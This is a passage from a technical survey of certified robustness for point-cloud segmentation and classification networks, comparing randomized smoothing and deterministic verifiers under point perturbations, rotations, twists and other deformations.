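For 2,048 points at a root-mean-square distance of 0.5 from the origin, ‖x‖₂ is about 22.6. The bound stays within R = 0.17 only if ρ is below about 0.007, so the radius before scaling is about 1/24 of the radius SegCertify reports.

There are at least two ways to avoid this loss. The certifier could add noise to the raw coordinates and treat scaling as the first step of the base model. The smoothing theorem would then apply to the raw coordinates, but the network would have to handle objects whose size varies between noisy copies. Alternatively, the certifier could take the scale from a trusted source, such as the known units of the scanner. Fischer and colleagues did not test either approach.

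### Reordered and rotated objects

Some changes have a large ℓ2 norm but leave the object's shape unchanged. Randomly shuffling the rows of a 2,048-point cloud leaves the set of points identical, but typically gives a norm of about 32 if the root-mean-square distance from the centre is 0.5. Rotation also produces a large norm. If every point lies 0.5 from the axis, a certified radius of R = 0.17 covers a turn of 0.4°, and R = 1.16 covers a turn of 2.9°.

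Jan Schuchardt, Yan Scholten and Stephan Günnemann address this problem in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*. A group is a set of transformations, such as all rotations, in which combining any two gives a transformation in the set and each has an inverse. A task is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the correct output to match. In part segmentation, reordering the points should reorder the labels in the same way, and rotating the object should leave the labels unchanged.

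They measure the distance between two clouds after the best possible alignment:

$$\hat{d}(x, x') = \min_{g}\, \|x - g \cdot x'\|_2$$

where g ranges over the group. For reorderings, rotations and translations together, this is known as the registration distance, and a rotated airplane is at distance zero from the original. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann prove that no other distance has the three properties they want. It must be equal for all transformed versions of x′, never exceed the ordinary distance, and be as large as those two conditions allow. The first two conditions mean that it can't exceed the ordinary distance from x to any transformed version of x′, and the third raises it to the smallest of those distances.

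A prediction f(x) then counts as robust if

$$\max_{\|x - x'\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \max_{g}\; d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\; g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x')\big) \le \delta$$

The attacker makes a small perturbation and then applies any transformation in the group. The test undoes the transformation on the output and measures what changed. For segmentation, d_out can be the number of changed labels and δ can be zero.

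If the model is equivariant, g⁻¹ · f(g · x′) equals f(x′), and the condition reduces to ordinary robustness. An ordinary ℓ2 certificate then already covers every cloud within a registration distance of R. The paper also proves that smoothing preserves equivariance if both the noise and the vote are equivariant. Gaussian noise with the same σ for every coordinate is equivariant under reorderings, rotations, translations and reflections, because its distribution is the same for every point and in every direction. A separate majority vote for each point is also equivariant, since these transformations either reorder the part labels or leave them unchanged.

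For SegCertify, protection against reordering depends on the base model. PointNet treats all points identically, so its smoothed version is protected. PointNet++ needs a starting point for its farthest point sampling, and if the code always uses the first row, reordering can change the labels. Shuffling the rows at random before each run and restoring the order of the labels afterwards would fix this, because the probability of each label would no longer depend on the original order. Neither network is invariant to rotation, so a certificate for either covers only the tiny rotations that fit within R.

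Schuchardt and Günnemann's earlier paper, *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, built rotation-invariant classifiers by centring each object, finding its principal axes, running PointNet or DGCNN on every pose consistent with those axes, and averaging the scores. The paper tested these by adding random perturbations of norm 0.1 to ModelNet40 objects and rotating the objects by up to 10°. With σ = 0.1, the ordinary certificate covered almost nothing at 2°, as expected, because a 2° rotation moves a typical cloud by about 0.5, or five times σ. The certificate that allows for the best-aligning rotation hardly changed with the angle.

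They also tried to certify a larger region than the ordinary certificate plus alignment does. For translations, they showed that this is impossible, because subtracting the average displacement from every point already gives the best certificate available from the same information. For rotations, a strictly larger region exists, which they found by repeating the worst-case argument behind the smoothing theorem for rotation-invariant base models only. The gain is large when the object is small relative to the noise. In one artificial case, with σ = 0.5, a label probability of 0.8 and a cloud of norm 0.01, the certified displacement rose from 0.4 to 0.73. On the rotated ModelNet40 objects, the stronger certificate covered no additional samples.

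None of these experiments involves part labels. The 2023 paper tests point clouds only on classification, and only under reordering. It tests the full registration distance on the task of predicting the forces on atoms in a molecule, which should rotate with the molecule. Rotation-invariant part segmentation would probably lose some accuracy on ShapeNet because the network could no longer use the objects' shared standard orientation. Scaling also fits the framework less well, because shrinking two clouds shrinks the distance between them. For such transformations, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann discuss a definition that requires robustness for every scaled version of the clean object, but they consider it a less faithful extension of the usual idea.

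### When a moved point lands on another part

All the certificates for SegCertify require a point to keep its label wherever it moves. This makes sense if the displacement is a measurement error. A scanner that misplaces a point from a chair leg has still measured the leg, so the correct label is "leg" even if the recorded position lies on the seat. It makes less sense if a robot uses the labels to decide where to grip, since the label should then describe what is at the recorded position.

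Some researchers have proposed defining robustness in terms of the perturbed input's true label. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann point out that this label is usually unknown. Symmetries are an exception, because we know how reordering or rotation affects the labels. We have no such rule for a single point that ends up halfway between a chair's seat and one of its legs.

At small radii, the choice affects few points at a time. An attacker with R = 0.17 can move at most 11 of 2,048 points by 0.05 or more. With R = 1.16, the attacker can move 541 points, over a quarter of the object, that far. Many of them could end up on another part, so requiring all of them to keep their labels is much harder to justify.

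Fixed labels also conflict with reordering. If two points a distance d apart are labelled wing and fuselage, an attacker can exchange their positions with a budget of d√2. This gives the original cloud with two rows swapped, so an order-independent model must swap the two labels. If both points had certificates with a radius of at least d√2, both labels would have to stay the same, so at most one of the points can have such a certificate.

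This limit follows from order-independence alone, so neither a better network nor a better proof can remove it. At R = 0.17, certified points with different labels must be more than 0.12 apart. The distance grows to 0.41 at R = 0.58 and to 0.82 at R = 1.16, where many objects have room for only one certified part. Some of the abstentions on ShapeNet therefore result from this limit rather than from a weakness of PointNet++. The limit is looser for networks that receive surface normals which the attacker can't change. Swapping the positions of two points doesn't swap their normals, so the result is a reordering of the original input only if the two normals are equal. This may partly explain why normals raise certified accuracy so much.

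The definition of equivariant robustness has the same difficulty if it covers all labels at once. Near a seam, d is tiny, so even the correct labelling would fail the test at almost any useful ε. An appendix to *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* allows the definition to cover only a chosen subset of the outputs and to limit each point's movement separately. The subset could be the points on which SegCertify does not abstain. The test must undo the reordering before it selects the subset, or it will compare the labels of different points.

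A certificate could also require labels to stay the same only for points the attacker does not move. SegCertify would not benefit directly, because it adds noise to every point, including the one being labelled. Leaving that point free of noise would probably make its label more stable, and the certificate would still cover movements of all the other points. But each point would then need its own set of noisy copies, which would multiply the running time by up to 2,048.

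## Deterministic verification of small networks

Deterministic verification needs no random samples. Lorenz and colleagues used it to prove that a small PointNet keeps over 95% of its correct part labels when an object turns by up to 10° about its vertical axis. By comparison, SegCertify's radius of 0.17 covers a turn of only about 0.4°. However, deterministic proofs of robustness to individually moved points seem to exist only for networks that classify whole objects.

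### Carrying bounds through the layers

A verifier encloses all allowed inputs in a simple shape, such as a box. It then bounds the output of each layer in turn and checks whether the correct label's score stays above every other score. If it does, no allowed input can change the label. The bounds are usually wider than the true range of outputs, so the check can fail even for a robust label.

The cheapest bounds are intervals, which give a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Linear relaxation is more precise because it bounds each neuron by two linear functions of the network's input. Linear layers pass such functions on exactly, but other steps need an approximation. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If its input z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the usual pair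 of bounds:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the values of ReLU at l and u, and the verifier can set the slope α of the lower line.

A small network adapted from an example by Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) shows the gain. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 \in [-1, 3], \qquad z_2 = x_2 - x_1 \in [-3, 1]$$

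Suppose a wrong label's score is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). Interval bounds add the two highest values and give 3 + 1 = 4. Linear relaxation uses the upper lines 0.75z₁ + 0.75 and 0.25z₂ + 0.75, whose sum is

$$0.5x_1 + x_2 + 1.5 \;\le\; 3.5$$

The true maximum is 3. Intervals overshoot it because z₁ is largest when x₁ = 2 and z₂ is largest when x₁ = 0, and x₁ can't take both values at once. The linear functions keep x₁ as a variable, so part of the error cancels. If the correct label has a fixed score of 3.8, linear relaxation certifies it but intervals do not. If the score is 3.2, neither method certifies the label, although it is robust.

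### Bounding a rotation

When an object rotates, a single angle θ determines the positions of all its points. 3DCertify, the verifier of Lorenz and colleagues, bounds each coordinate by linear functions of θ and carries these bounds through the network. Using boxes around the points' paths instead would let every point move independently.

It obtains these functions from a first-order Taylor approximation around the middle of the range, t:

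$$f(\theta) = f(t) + (\theta - t)\,f'(t) + R, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - t)^2 f''(\xi)$$

Here ξ is an unknown angle between t and θ. Evaluating R over the whole range with interval arithmetic gives constant lower and upper bounds on the error. Adding each constant to the linear part gives a lower and an upper bound that hold for every angle in the range.

For the point (1, 1, 1) and a range of ±90°, Lorenz and colleagues find that the error R in the first coordinate lies between −2.47 and 1.23, which is too wide to be useful. But R shrinks with the square of the range, and at ±2.5° it lies between −0.001 and 0. 3DCertify can therefore split a large range into small pieces and certify each one separately.

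Splitting the range of rotations takes little computation for one angle but much more for several. With pieces 2° wide, a range of ±5° requires 5 pieces for one axis and 125 for three. Among the objects that a 64-point PointNet classified correctly, 3DCertify certified 95.7% for rotations of up to ±60° about the vertical axis, but only 58.7% for rotations of up to ±5° about all three axes.

The Taylor method works for any twice continuously differentiable deformation, including twisting and tapering, and for combinations of such deformations. It is exact for shearing, because shearing is linear in its parameters. Lorenz and colleagues also adapted DeepG, an image method that finds nearly optimal linear bounds by sampling and optimisation. DeepG certified slightly more objects in a few cases, but it took 65 seconds to compute the bounds for a combined twist, taper and rotation, while the Taylor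 method took 0.065 seconds.

### Bounding max-pooling

PointNet's max-pooling step takes the largest of hundreds or thousands of values, whereas pooling layers in image networks usually compare only a few. DeepPoly, the general verifier that 3DCertify builds on, bounds the maximum from above by a constant, the highest value that any of the pooled inputs can reach. This constant does not depend on θ, so the verifier loses the relationship to θ that it had preserved through the earlier layers.

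Take y = max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly's upper bound is y ≤ 1. Lorenz and colleagues consider the cases where x₁ is larger and where x₂ is larger, and compute the smallest convex shape that contains both. One of its faces gives

$$y \le 0.25 + 0.75\,x_2$$

When x₂ is 0, this bound is 0.25 instead of 1. The time needed to compute the convex shape grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify pools in small groups and then pools the results. In a test, groups of 4, 8 and 12 all certified 93.5% of objects, but the time per object rose from 56 to 119 seconds.

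The table shows the share of correctly classified objects certified for a rotation of ±3° about the vertical axis, without splitting.

| Points per object | DeepPoly pooling bound | 3DCertify pooling bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

The new bound helps most on larger clouds, but it does not stop the decline. These networks may be just as robust with 1,024 points as with 64, since the decline could come entirely from the looser bounds.

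### Part labels under rotation

For part segmentation, Lorenz and colleagues trained a PointNet without alignment networks on ShapeNet objects with 64 points each. It reached an IoU of 0.82. DeepPoly could not handle the steps that copy the global feature to every point and join it to the point's own features, so they wrote new bounds for those steps.

They then rotated the objects about the vertical axis, dividing the range of angles into 5° intervals. The percentages are out of the points that the network labelled correctly.

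| Bounds on the rotation | ±5° | ±10° |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| Intervals with finer implicit splitting | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| Taylor relaxation | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Adapted DeepG | 96.6% | 95.7% |

With 1,024 points per object, 3DCertify certified 95.5% at ±5°.

These figures are percentages of the points the network labels correctly, whereas SegCertify's are percentages of all points. If the network labels 85% of points correctly, 96.5% of those is about 82% of all points. Lorenz and colleagues do not report per-point accuracy, so an exact conversion is impossible. SegCertify's 62% of all points is equivalent to about 69% of the number that an ordinary PointNet++ labels correctly. Even after conversion, the figures are not directly comparable, because one concerns rotations and the other arbitrary small displacements.

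Between 96.5% and 100% of the correct labels stay correct under every rotation of up to 5°, so tighter bounds could raise the certified share by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Segmentation does surprisingly well with 1,024 points, given that the classifier of that size reached only 37.1% on a similar range. The architecture probably explains much of the difference. The classifier uses only pooled features. In the segmentation network, only 128 of the 576 features used to label a point come from pooling, and the other 448 are the point's own, so loose pooling bounds affect the result less. Segmentation results are also counted per point rather than per object, so a point can pass even if other points on the same object fail.

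Lorenz and colleagues did not test part segmentation under any other deformation, such as twisting, tapering or rotation about other axes. *TPC*, the smoothing method for deformations, later used 3DCertify for comparison.

### Individually moved points

Lorenz and colleagues also certified object classifiers against an attacker who may shift every coordinate of every point by up to 0.01. The training method affected the results far more than the choice of verifier. They could not certify any objects for classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training helped, but much less than provable training, which computes interval bounds during training and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer.

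| Training (with max-pooling) | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |

With 2,048 points, provable training gave 77.4% accuracy and certified 94.9% of the correctly classified objects, or about 73% of all objects. SegCertify would need an ℓ2 radius of 0.78 to cover the same attacker on a cloud of this size. Without surface normals, it certified 30% of part labels at R = 0.82. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that provable training is worth trying on part segmentation when the threat is a small shift of every point.

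Lorenz and colleagues did not run this experiment on part segmentation, and nobody else appears to have done so. Their interval results for rotation come closest. Intervals let each point move independently within a flat box around its path, so the 44.1% in the rotation table also covers these independent movements. For a point 0.5 from the axis, a 5° turn gives a box at most about 0.04 wide. But the boxes allow no vertical movement and shrink toward zero width near the axis, so this guarantee is much weaker than one for all displacements up to a fixed ε.

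### Alignment networks and tighter pooling bounds

PointNet's alignment networks multiply the points or their features by a matrix computed from the cloud. An attacker who moves the points changes both factors of the product, and 3DCertify has no efficient bounds for that. Mu and colleagues supply them in a verifier called 3DVerifier. Suppose a lies between l_a and u_a, and b between l_b and u_b. Because (a − l_a)(b − l_b) and (a − l_a)(u_b − b) can't be negative, multiplying them out gives

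$$l_b\,a + l_a\,b - l_a l_b \;\le\; ab \;\le\; u_b\,a + l_a\,b - l_a u_b$$

Both bounds are linear in a and b, so the verifier can continue as before. If a coordinate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a matrix entry between 0.9 and 1.1, then at the midpoint of both ranges, the bounds on their product are 0.49 and 0.51, and the true product is 0.50.

Mu and colleagues tested 3DVerifier only on object classification, using 100 ModelNet40 objects. For each object, they searched for the largest perturbation they could certify. On a five-layer PointNet with 1,024 points and no alignment network, the largest certified ℓ∞ perturbation averaged 0.0135, compared with 0.0085 for 3DCertify. Attacks on the same network needed an average of 0.0345, so the true limit lies in between.

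With alignment networks, the average certified ℓ∞ size rose to between 0.109 and 0.554, depending on the network. The upper end is hard to believe for clouds scaled to the unit sphere. If a chair and a lamp both had a certified size of 0.55, and their points could be paired so that no coordinate differed by more than 1.1, the cloud halfway between them would lie within 0.55 of both, and the network would have to label it both chair and lamp. Most objects in a unit sphere can probably be paired this way. The clouds may have had a different scale in this test, since the attack distances also rose sharply. The smallest certified sizes were between 0.0003 and 0.029.

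The paper's rule for max-pooling is also a problem. When no input is certain to be the largest, Mu and colleagues bound the maximum from above by the input with the highest upper limit. In the pooling example above, this gives y ≤ x₂, which is false when x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1. The bound is valid if the code instead uses that input's upper limit, as DeepPoly does. As printed, the rule could certify labels that are not robust, so the results with max-pooling need an independent check.

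Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a valid pooling bound that needs no convex shapes. Their method, MaxLin, finds the input i with the highest upper limit u_i and the input j with the second highest, u_j. Unless x_i is certain to be the largest, the bound is

$$y \;\le\; u_j + \frac{u_i - u_j}{u_i - l_i}\,(x_i - l_i)$$

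This line rises from u_j to u_i as x_i goes from its lowest to its highest value, so it is never below x_i or any other input. In the example it gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound as 3DCertify, but it can pool all points at once.

On ordinarily trained 64-point PointNet classifiers, with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.005, MaxLin certified 41 of 86 objects (47.7%) instead of 35 (40.7%) and cut the time per object from 96 to 37 seconds. With 256 points, MaxLin and the method it was compared with both certified only 4.5%. MaxLin's improvement is useful but small compared with that of provable training, which raised the certified share for the 64-point classifier from 0% to 91.4% at twice the perturbation size.

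3DVerifier also accepts ℓ2 limits, but Mu and colleagues define them for each point separately, so their values are not comparable with SegCertify's R. Standard bound propagation is poorly suited to a limit on the whole cloud because it encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box whose corners lie much further out. According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), this can make the linear bounds looser by a factor of up to √n for n inputs, or about 78 for the 6,144 coordinates of a ShapeNet cloud.

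### Why neighbourhood grouping is hard to bound

Most later networks share PointNet++'s abrupt choice of neighbours. *Sparse Convolutions on Continuous Domains for Point Cloud and Event Stream Networks* (2020) points out that using the k nearest neighbours instead of a fixed radius does not avoid this, because the output jumps when the k-th and (k+1)-th nearest points swap order.

A small perturbation can leave many of these choices undetermined. If every coordinate may shift by 0.01, the distance between two points can change by up to 0.035. PointNet++ first groups points within a radius of 0.2, so any point between 0.165 and 0.235 from the centre could fall inside or outside the neighbourhood. On a flat, evenly sampled surface, this ring contains about 70% as many points as the neighbourhood itself. A neighbourhood of 30 points would therefore have about 21 points in the ring, giving about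 two million possible combinations.

PointNet++ takes a maximum over each group of points, so a verifier would not have to try every possible grouping. The maximum over the points certain to be in a group gives a lower bound, and the maximum over all the points that could be in it gives an upper bound. But the group centres can also change, and in farthest point sampling one changed choice can change all the later ones. Qi and colleagues found that PointNet++'s classification accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.17% across random starting points, but average accuracy does not bound the effect on any one object.

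Graph networks such as DGCNN add another difficulty. *Dual-Neighborhood Deep Fusion Network for Point Cloud Analysis* (2021) explains that DGCNN finds new nearest neighbours at every layer. After the first layer, it compares learned features instead of positions. Loose bounds on these features leave more neighbours possible, which makes the next layer's bounds looser.

Rotating an object does not change the distances between its points, so PointNet++ selects the same centres and groups at every angle, provided that sampling starts from the same point. The weights it uses to pass features back to the points also depend only on distances. A verifier could therefore compute the groups once and bound only the rotated coordinates within them. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would not work directly for DGCNN, which chooses each point's neighbours using learned features that can change as the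 object rotates.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

No new deterministic verifier for point cloud networks seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The most recent certificate, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a vote among sub-clouds rather than bounds on the network's layers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 30 scored benchmarks, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but no point cloud networks.

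General verifiers may now be able to handle PointNet segmentation without special code. The winner of the competition, α,β-CROWN, supports max-pooling and networks whose layers branch and rejoin, which DeepPoly could not handle in 2021. It also splits difficult cases into smaller ones automatically. Verifiers have also become easier to write. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was built in two months with an AI coding tool.

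Neighbourhood grouping remains a gap in verification. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends a general verifier to graph networks with uncertain node and link values, but it assumes the pattern of links is fixed. This would suit PointNet++ better when the whole point cloud rotates than when points move separately, because rotation doesn't change which points are neighbours. For large image segmentation networks, *NNV3* treats exact verification as intractable and offers a sampling-based mode with probabilistic guarantees.

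### Guarantees for the network itself

The rotation result also covers the angles that fall between those a tester might sample, and it has no allowed risk α. It applies to an ordinary PointNet, which labels an object in a single run and never abstains, unlike SegCertify's smoothed model. A user of 3DCertify still has to run the verifier on each new object to get a certificate, but not to get the labels.

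A deterministic proof can still be wrong if the software carries it out incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run with rounding, so answers very close to a decision boundary can differ. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The part segmentation results so far come from a single implementation, so running a second, independently written verifier on the same PointNet would be a good check.

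## Smoothing over rotations, twists and other deformations

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to large rotations and twists if the certifier adds noise to the angle of the deformation rather than to each point's coordinates. Wenda Chu, Linyi Li and Bo Li did this in *TPC* and guaranteed correct labels for 70.8% of ShapeNet points under every rotation about the vertical axis. Each certificate covers only the kind of deformation it was made for. The usual theorem does not apply to rotations about all three axes, so they need extra care.

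### Noise on the angle

Let ψ_β(x) be the cloud x after a deformation with parameters β. For a rotation about the vertical axis, β is a single angle. The smoothed model deforms the cloud by random amounts and takes a vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}_{\beta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big(f(\psi_\beta(x)) = c\big)$$

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proved that a label with probability p above one half remains the most likely label under every deformation whose parameters have a norm below σΦ⁻¹(p). The formula is the same as for moved points, but σ and the radius are now angles. If σ is 20° and the network labels a point as wing in 95% of the randomly rotated copies, wing remains the majority label for any rotation of less than 33°.

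The theorem has one condition. Two deformations in a row must equal a single deformation with the sum of their parameters:

$$\psi_\beta \circ \psi_\gamma = \psi_{\beta+\gamma}$$

If an attacker rotates an airplane by γ and the certifier then rotates it by a random β, the network receives the original airplane rotated by β + γ. The angles of the noisy copies therefore follow the same bell curve as without the attack, but centred on γ instead of zero, so the worst-case argument for coordinates also works for angles.

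Images fail this condition even for simple rotations, because a rotated image has to be fitted back onto the pixel grid. Rotating it back does not restore the original exactly, and much of the 2020 paper is about bounding the resulting error. Point clouds have no grid, so a rotation can be undone exactly, apart from rounding.

Noise on the rotation angle also reduces accuracy much less than noise on the coordinates. Rotation preserves all distances between an object's points, and a network trained on rotated objects can label a rotated copy almost as well as the original.

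### Additive, composable and indirectly composable deformations

Chu, Li and Li sort deformations by what happens when two of them follow each other.

Additive deformations meet the condition above. One example is shearing, which shifts each point sideways in proportion to its height:

$$(x, y, z) \;\to\; (x + \theta_1 z,\; y + \theta_2 z,\; z)$$

A shear does not change the height z, so a second shear adds its θ₁ and θ₂ to those of the first. Rotation about the vertical axis is also additive, as is twisting, which turns each point by an angle proportional to its height. To certify these deformations, Chu, Li and Li run the network on 1,000 randomly deformed copies of the point cloud, compute a lower confidence bound on p and apply the formula for the radius. A twist combined with a rotation about the same axis is additive in two parameters, and the certifier can choose a different noise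 level for each.

In a composable family, two deformations in a row still give a member of the family, but the parameters need not add up. Linear maps, which send each point p to (I + A)p for a 3×3 matrix A, are an example. If the attacker applies A and the certifier applies random noise B, the result is

$$(I+B)(I+A) = I + A + B(I+A)$$

The attack shifts the noise by A, as in the additive case, but it also stretches the noise by I + A. Chu, Li and Li bound the effect of the stretching, which lowers the usable probability from p to some smaller p̃, and obtain the radius

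$$R = \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p)}{1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p)}$$

Here the size of A is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The radius stays below 1 no matter how large σ is. A matrix of size 1 can flatten the object completely, and every noisy copy of a flat object is flat, so votes on the original object provide no information about the flattened one.

Tapering is only indirectly composable. It narrows or widens an object along its height by multiplying x and y by 1 + θz. Two tapers in a row multiply them by

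$$(1+\alpha z)(1+\beta z) = 1 + (\alpha+\beta)z + \alpha\beta z^2$$

and no single taper produces the z² term. Chu, Li and Li therefore return to Gaussian noise on the coordinates. They choose M + 1 evenly spaced tapers between −r and r and certify an ℓ2 radius around each tapered cloud. If the radii are large enough to cover all the tapers in between, and the label is the same every time, it holds for the whole range. In a unit sphere, no point moves by more than half the change in θ, so for N points it is enough that

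$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_j) \;\ge\; \frac{r\sqrt{N}}{2M} \quad \text{for every } j$$

where p_j is the probability of the label at the j-th taper.

This takes far more computation than the additive method. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and tapers up to r = 0.5, the condition requires 21 tapers for 64 points and 115 for 2,048 points. Chu, Li and Li use 10,000 noisy copies for each taper.

They treat rotations about arbitrary axes the same way. These rotations are composable, but the noise distribution after an attack is too complicated for a usable formula. The certifier must cover all axes and angles, so the number of rotations to test grows with M³. For angles up to 10° and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, their sampling scheme needs roughly 6,400 rotations for a 64-point cloud and about a million for 2,048 points, assuming a root-mean-square distance of 0.5 from the centre.

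In classifying 64-point ModelNet40 objects, *TPC* certified 81.3% of objects for every rotation about the vertical axis. For rotations about any axis, it certified 78.5% for angles up to 5°, but only 55.5% for angles up to 15°.

### Certified part labels on ShapeNet

For part segmentation, Chu, Li and Li used a PointNet with 64 points per object. The table gives all their results, with those of the deterministic verifier 3DCertify for comparison.

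| Deformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±5° | 87.8% | 85.7% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±10° | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±180° | 70.8% | not reported |
| Shearing | 0.2 | 86.1% | not reported |
| Twisting | ±180° | 74.5% | not reported |

A shear of 0.2 moves a point at height 1 sideways by 0.2. A twist of 180° turns points at heights 1 and −1 by half a turn in opposite directions.

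Both columns are percentages of all points. Lorenz and colleagues originally reported percentages of correctly labelled points, which were 96.6% and 95.7%. The new figures are 88.7% and 88.6% of the old ones, so Chu, Li and Li must have multiplied by a per-point accuracy of about that size. They do not explain where they got that accuracy.

Smoothing's lead of one to two percentage points is too small to show that it gives tighter guarantees, because the two methods certified different networks and a slightly more accurate PointNet could account for the whole difference. 3DCertify also needs no random samples, so it is at least as attractive as smoothing for small rotations about one axis.

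Smoothing has a clearer advantage in the range of angles it covers, although 3DCertify might also work at ±180°, where it has no entry. Lorenz and colleagues had already certified classifiers up to ±60°, and they divided their angles into 5° intervals, so the full circle would take 72 intervals. Twisting looks harder for their method. On 64-point classifiers, it certified 20.3% of objects for twists of up to 20°, while smoothing certified 83.8%.

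All five rows concern additive deformations. Chu, Li and Li report no part segmentation results for tapering, linear maps or rotations about arbitrary axes, so the methods that need more computation remain untested on this task.

Their 99.9% confidence level may also apply only to each point, not to the whole object. They describe a correction for testing many tapers or rotations, but none for testing many points. If each of an object's 64 labels has its own risk of 0.001, the chance that at least one certificate is false could be as high as 6.4%. SegCertify's Holm correction would fix this with little loss of radius. If all 1,000 copies agree, its strictest level would lower the largest possible radius from 2.46σ to 2.29σ.

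The 70.8% for the full circle could probably be higher. To certify ±180° with Gaussian noise, a point needs a vote share of at least Φ(180°/σ). This is 84% at σ = 180° and 69% at σ = 360°, and it approaches 50% as the noise spreads evenly around the circle. The certifier could reach that limit by drawing the angle uniformly from the full circle. Rotating the object first would then not change the distribution of the copies, so any majority label would hold at every angle.

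The network must already be able to label rotated objects. In *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization*, an ordinary PointNet++ had an mIoU of 38.7 on objects randomly rotated about the vertical axis, compared with 86.9 when each object was in its best-scoring pose. Chu, Li and Li avoid this problem by training their base models on deformed objects.

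### SegCertify's rotation test

Fischer and colleagues also tried SegCertify on rotations, in an appendix to their segmentation paper. They added Gaussian noise to the three angles that describe a 3D rotation, and used one of their existing PointNet++ networks. This network takes surface normals as input and had been trained with coordinate noise at σ = 0.5, but not on rotated objects. Without smoothing, it labelled 77% of points correctly.

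With the threshold τ at 0.75 and σ at 0.125, SegCertify labelled 69% of points correctly and abstained on 16%, at a radius of about 0.085 radians (4.8°). Doubling σ doubled the radius to about 0.17 radians (9.7°), but reduced correct labels to 61% and raised abstentions to 26%. An attacker who rotates the object also rotates its normals, and the random rotations can do the same, so this test does not rely on normals staying fixed.

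These figures rely on the 2020 theorem, and three rotation angles do not meet its condition. Under that condition, combining two rotations would amount to adding their angles, so their order would never matter. But turning the point (0, 0, 1) by 90° about the x-axis and then by 90° about the y-axis moves it to (0, −1, 0), while the opposite order moves it to (1, 0, 0). No other way of describing 3D rotations by three numbers avoids this problem.

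The certificates at 0.085 and 0.17 radians are therefore unproven. *TPC* describes SegCertify's rotation certificate as covering only rotations about a fixed axis. The theorem supports that case, but the case in the appendix is different.

The error is probably modest at these radii. Changing the order of two turns, of 0.25 and 0.17 radians about perpendicular axes, changes the final orientation by about 0.04 radians (2.4°). That is a quarter of the larger radius, so the true guarantee may not be much smaller than the reported one, but someone would have to derive it.

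Fischer and colleagues also suggest certifying all rotations at once by choosing a very large σ, which would be about 8 radians at τ = 0.75. At that scale, the angles are far from additive.

The certifier could repair the certificate by restricting the attacker to rotations about one axis or by using the grid of rotations from *TPC*. It could also use more general theorems from two papers on images. *GSmooth* (2022) treats additive transformations as a special case of "resolvable" ones, for which two applications in a row equal a single application with suitably chosen parameters. *General Lipschitz* (2023) bounds how fast a smoothed classifier's output can change with the parameters of resolvable transformations and their combinations.

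The simplest way to protect against every 3D rotation is to draw the random rotation uniformly from all possible orientations. Rotating the object beforehand then leaves the distribution of copies unchanged, as on the circle, so the guarantee does not require additivity. Three independent Gaussian angles do not produce this distribution for any σ. With uniform rotations, however, the network must label objects in every orientation, including upside down, and the result can be only as good as its majority vote over all of them.

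### 3DeformRS certifies whole objects

In *3DeformRS*, Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022) smooth over the same kinds of deformation but certify only object classification. They tested four networks on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. For rotations, they draw each angle uniformly between −λ and λ. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the certified radius, measured as the sum of the absolute angles, is λ($p_A$ − $p_B$). For other deformations, they use Gaussian noise and the usual formula.

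Training on deformed objects made a large difference to certified robustness. A PointNet trained on ModelNet40 objects rotated about the vertical axis had an average certified radius of 2.64 radians for these rotations, close to the maximum of π. On ScanObjectNN, where PointNet was not trained on rotated objects, the average was 0.30 radians. For two other networks, training on deformed objects improved most certificates and changed clean accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

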